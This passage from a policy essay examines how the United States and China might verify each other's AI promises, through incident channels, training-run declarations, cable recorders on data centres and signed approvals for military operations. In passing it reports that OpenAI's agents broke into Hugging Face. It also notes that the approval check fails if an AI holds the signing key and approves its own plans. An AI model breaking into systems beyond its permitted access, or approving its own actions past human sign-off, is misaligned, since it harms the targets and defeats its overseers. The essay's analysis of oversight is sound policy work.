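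By this reasoning, a public body should carry out use audits of developers, because few records are more sensitive than those of what executives tell their most powerful models to do. That body might need hundreds of staff. But a developer may fear a government auditor more than a private one. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, a company could reasonably worry that officials would use an audit finding to make unrelated demands.

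The study covers only private companies. Auditing a government raises a different problem for a public auditor, because ministers should not appoint their own auditors. A court could make the appointment, or the legislature could, under a rule that requires the governing party to win opposition votes.

AI Frontiers favors making developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, which gives it a better reason to be strict than a fee from the developer would. Insurance suits harms that lead to claims, such as a model helping someone damage a power station. It works poorly for secret abuses, because victims who never find out cannot sue, so the insurer loses nothing by missing the abuse.

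For use audits of developers, the most promising arrangement is probably a pool of licensed private auditors, assigned at random by a public body and paid from a levy on the industry. The public body would also repeat some of their checks, as in Gujarat. Each developer could strike one or two names from the list, as lawyers can with jurors, so that it could exclude a competitor's former employee but couldn't choose a friendly auditor.

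## Applying the tests to the United States and China

The United States and China can offer each other inspection rights, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their missile treaties. But neither is likely to trust the other's chips, and the country in the lead has less reason to slow down. In 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about AI accidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They announced no way to check either promise.

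### What the two governments agreed

President Trump visited Beijing in May, and President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI." According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

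On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the next talks to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, a week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

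Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the most concrete result officials have described from the November meetings. It goes further than a 2024 agreement between the two countries, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

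Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Its effect depends largely on what it means for a human to be "involved". A general who approves 500 AI-selected targets with one signature is involved, and an operator who has ten seconds to cancel a strike and does nothing is arguably involved too.

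In the same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chips, and he thought China was "probably many years behind."

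These controls probably make audits harder to arrange. If the American government is confident in its lead, it has less reason to negotiate. The controls also push Chinese developers towards using Chinese chips in data centres in China. Nvidia's attestation doesn't work on those chips, and outsiders can see less of what happens in those data centres than in rented ones abroad.

### Chinese views on verification

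Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should play to their own strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the talks. He also called for jointly preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Inspection and verification do not appear in the account. China's government had already warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation. Beijing has therefore endorsed several principles that an audit could test, but has not offered to be audited.

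Some Chinese scholars go much further. Dong (2026), who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that, contrary to the common view, the two countries can cooperate without first rebuilding trust. Dong points out that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other, and that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The essay also proposes most of what a use audit needs, namely tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, held by others as well as the developer.

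Dong objects that American institutions write most of the standards for judging whether a frontier model is dangerous, while American companies build the models and access to them depends more on political alliances than on safety records. Dong argues that Beijing cannot separate such a system from those companies' interests. Washington, meanwhile, gets little reassurance from a Chinese safety pledge that nobody outside China can check. Dong proposes that scientists from both countries and elsewhere design the checks together.

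However, the essay is about the safety of models and does not propose that either government show the other how it uses them. It is also one scholar's opinion, not policy. Even a willing Chinese government might have trouble choosing a body to do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI safety but that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

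### The joint paper of 24 November

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve American, Chinese and European authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how the two countries could check each other's promises. The paper draws on past cooperation between countries, then examines how to turn a broad goal into a claim specific enough to check. It divides the ways of checking into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

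Audits can rely on oversight (such as embedded assessors and inspectors), proof (such as zero-knowledge proofs) or infrastructure (such as network recorders and jointly guarded data centres). Shih and colleagues call the three approaches complementary, and the interior ministry's audit would need all of them: a proof about the log, a recorder to make the log complete and a person to judge ambiguous entries.

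The paper also discusses how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. It acknowledges that some of the mechanisms are much less mature than others, and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. The paper commits neither government to anything, but it is good evidence that Chinese and Western specialists can agree on how to describe the problem. The negotiators of 1963 never quite reached that kind of agreement about underground tests.

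This kind of research has a precedent. In 1988 American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada, so that each side could try out its instruments before relying on them. In an AI version, each country's engineers could attach their own recorder to the other's machines while those machines ran a public model on invented tasks.

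### Four possible audits

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. Satellites and spying need no consent, inspections need the host's permission, and some methods need special rules about chips. All ten are meant to catch unauthorised training or data centres, and none examines what a government asks a finished model to do. The table adds an audit of those requests and ranks four options from least to most intrusive.

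| Audit | What it would expose | Likely exemption | Hardware both sides must trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of AI incidents | Accidents and poor security | Military and intelligence systems | Only a secure line | Agreed |
| Declarations of large training runs | When new models are coming, and how much computing power is available | Training on classified computers | Usage meters and chip counts | Proposed by researchers |
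| Proof that a data centre does only declared work | Workloads, bottlenecks and perhaps location | Military data centres | Recorders on the cables | Proposed by researchers |
| Audits of each state's own use of AI | Operations and intentions | Most of what the rival wants to check | Recorders inside secret networks | No sponsor |

The exemptions are guesses, based on what governments have demanded in other agreements.

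### Incident notices

The United States and China both gain from hearing about accidents, because an accident can look like an attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, the Chinese government would have wanted to know quickly whether anyone in the US government had ordered it.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, or voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no verification or enforcement and don't restrain either country's AI, so Lonergan warns against treating them as arms control. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) defends a similarly modest approach called "AI safety in parallel," in which each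 country works on its own AI risks while the two share what they learn.

Modest agreements to give notice have led to inspections before, though slowly. In 1975, European and North American states agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops, but they had no right to check whether others complied. The Stockholm Document added inspections eleven years later.

The incident channel could also allow a very small use audit. Suppose agents running in a Chinese data centre break into an American hospital network, and Beijing says nobody told them to. Beijing would want the United States to believe it. If the data centre had been sending nightly commitments to a third party, Beijing could load the agents' logs into an enclave that both sides trust. A program would check that the logged actions match the attack the hospital recorded, and that the log contains no instruction to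 carry it out.

The log's completeness would be easier to check after an attack, because the Americans would already know what the agents did and could reject a log that left it out. The check would not rule out an order given earlier, for example by training the agents to attack hospitals. A state that had ordered the attack would refuse the check, probably citing national security. But an innocent government would have its own reason to let a rival examine its instructions, which is rare, and neither government has proposed such a check.

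### Declaring large training runs

Advance warning of the other side's training runs would be more useful to China, which is behind, than to the United States. The United States would mainly learn whether China was catching up, and it might think it could find that out by other means.

In Daley's account of how such an agreement might operate, national laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both countries would receive narrow reports of chip use, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for managed access if the figures did not match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences, such as more inspections or the loss of market access. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would also have to cooperate.

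Even this limited scheme could reveal how fast a country can bring computing power together, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, however, argues that the leading companies in both countries already understand most industry-level technical measures, so publishing them would hardly affect the balance between the two. That is plausible for general figures about computing power and data, but the argument does not cover the date and size of one laboratory's next training run, which a declaration would contain.

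The threshold would also go out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match today's threshold model with about a ninth of the computation, without having to declare it. A country could also split the work among several companies, or improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer. Daley warns that if a check finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model, it is too late to serve as a warning.

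Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and ban some dangerous research. When Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Verification could ease that worry, but Vance did not offer to accept verification.

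### Showing that a data centre does only declared work

A check on a data centre could help verify several promises. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples: that the chips are running finished models rather than training new ones, that the model in use passed certain tests, and that training follows an agreed program and data. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in such checks.

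Its pilot connects recorders to the network cables of a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats some of the recorded work to check whether the results match. Another company, Lucid Computing, has set up racks of H100s for outsiders to attack. A government-funded team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. These trials are small, but they will show how the equipment performs against people trying to fool it, which is better evidence than another paper design.

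Developers may be more interested than governments. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. American companies can't slow down together for long if they think Chinese companies will carry on, so they would gain from a reliable way to check both. Chinese developers, with fewer advanced chips, might welcome a slower American pace but would have to reveal how they get so much out of the chips they have.

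The audits cannot rely on Nvidia's own security features because China suspects back doors, and the United States is unlikely to accept a statement signed by a Chinese chip. The remaining option is to put recorders on the cables, because they don't depend on who made the processors.

Both governments would almost certainly exempt their military data centres. The audit could still show that a commercial data centre was not secretly training a military model. But it would not reveal much about use, because a data centre could run only an approved model, exactly as declared, even if that model was used all month to choose targets.

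### Auditing how each state uses AI

The Shenzhen statement is the natural place to start because it is a rule about how AI is used. To make it checkable, the two sides could narrow it to a requirement that a named officer sign an approval before an operation begins.

In one design, each army would send the other a cryptographic commitment of the same length every minute, whether or not an officer had approved anything, so that the timing and size of the messages would not reveal a coming attack. If one country later saw the other carry out a large strike, it could ask for proof that an earlier commitment contained a signed approval of that strike. The check would run in a neutral data centre and return only yes or no.

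This design avoids part of the completeness problem, because a missile strike is hard to hide. The country asking would start from a strike it had already seen, so it would not need a full list of operations. The design would not help with a cyberattack that nobody could trace. It would also fail if an AI system held the officer's signing key and approved its own plans.

The United States would have more to lose from equal rights to ask questions, because nearly all the questions would go to Washington, at least in peacetime. American forces captured Venezuela's president in January and have fought a war with Iran, whereas China has not fought a major war since 1979. China would face the greater risk in a crisis over Taiwan, when neither army would want to answer questions.

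An audit of domestic political uses of AI, such as profiling the opposition, is even less likely. Lonergan notes that China considers the security of the regime and the Communist Party when it assesses AI risks, so it would probably treat questions about domestic surveillance as an attack on the government. The United States has shown no wish to let China examine US agencies either. Each country's own citizens would gain the most from such an audit, but they don't take part in the negotiations.

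### Whether better technology would change the politics

Harack and colleagues argue that governments should invest in verification now because cheaper and safer checks make more agreements politically possible. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Daley replies that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists.

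The events of 2026 fit Daley's view better so far. The two governments set up the incident channel without any new verification technology. Trump's stated reason for resisting further guardrails was the American lead, not the difficulty of checking, so even a perfect recorder would not have changed it. But the optimists' claim about more intrusive audits has not had a fair test, because nobody can yet offer either government a recorder that the government itself has tried and failed to break.

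Research is worth doing even if Daley is right, since a government's estimate of its lead can change much faster than engineers can build and test equipment. A serious accident, or a Chinese model that unexpectedly matched the best American one, could within weeks make both governments want checks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they could approve joint trials on invented data without settling who is ahead.
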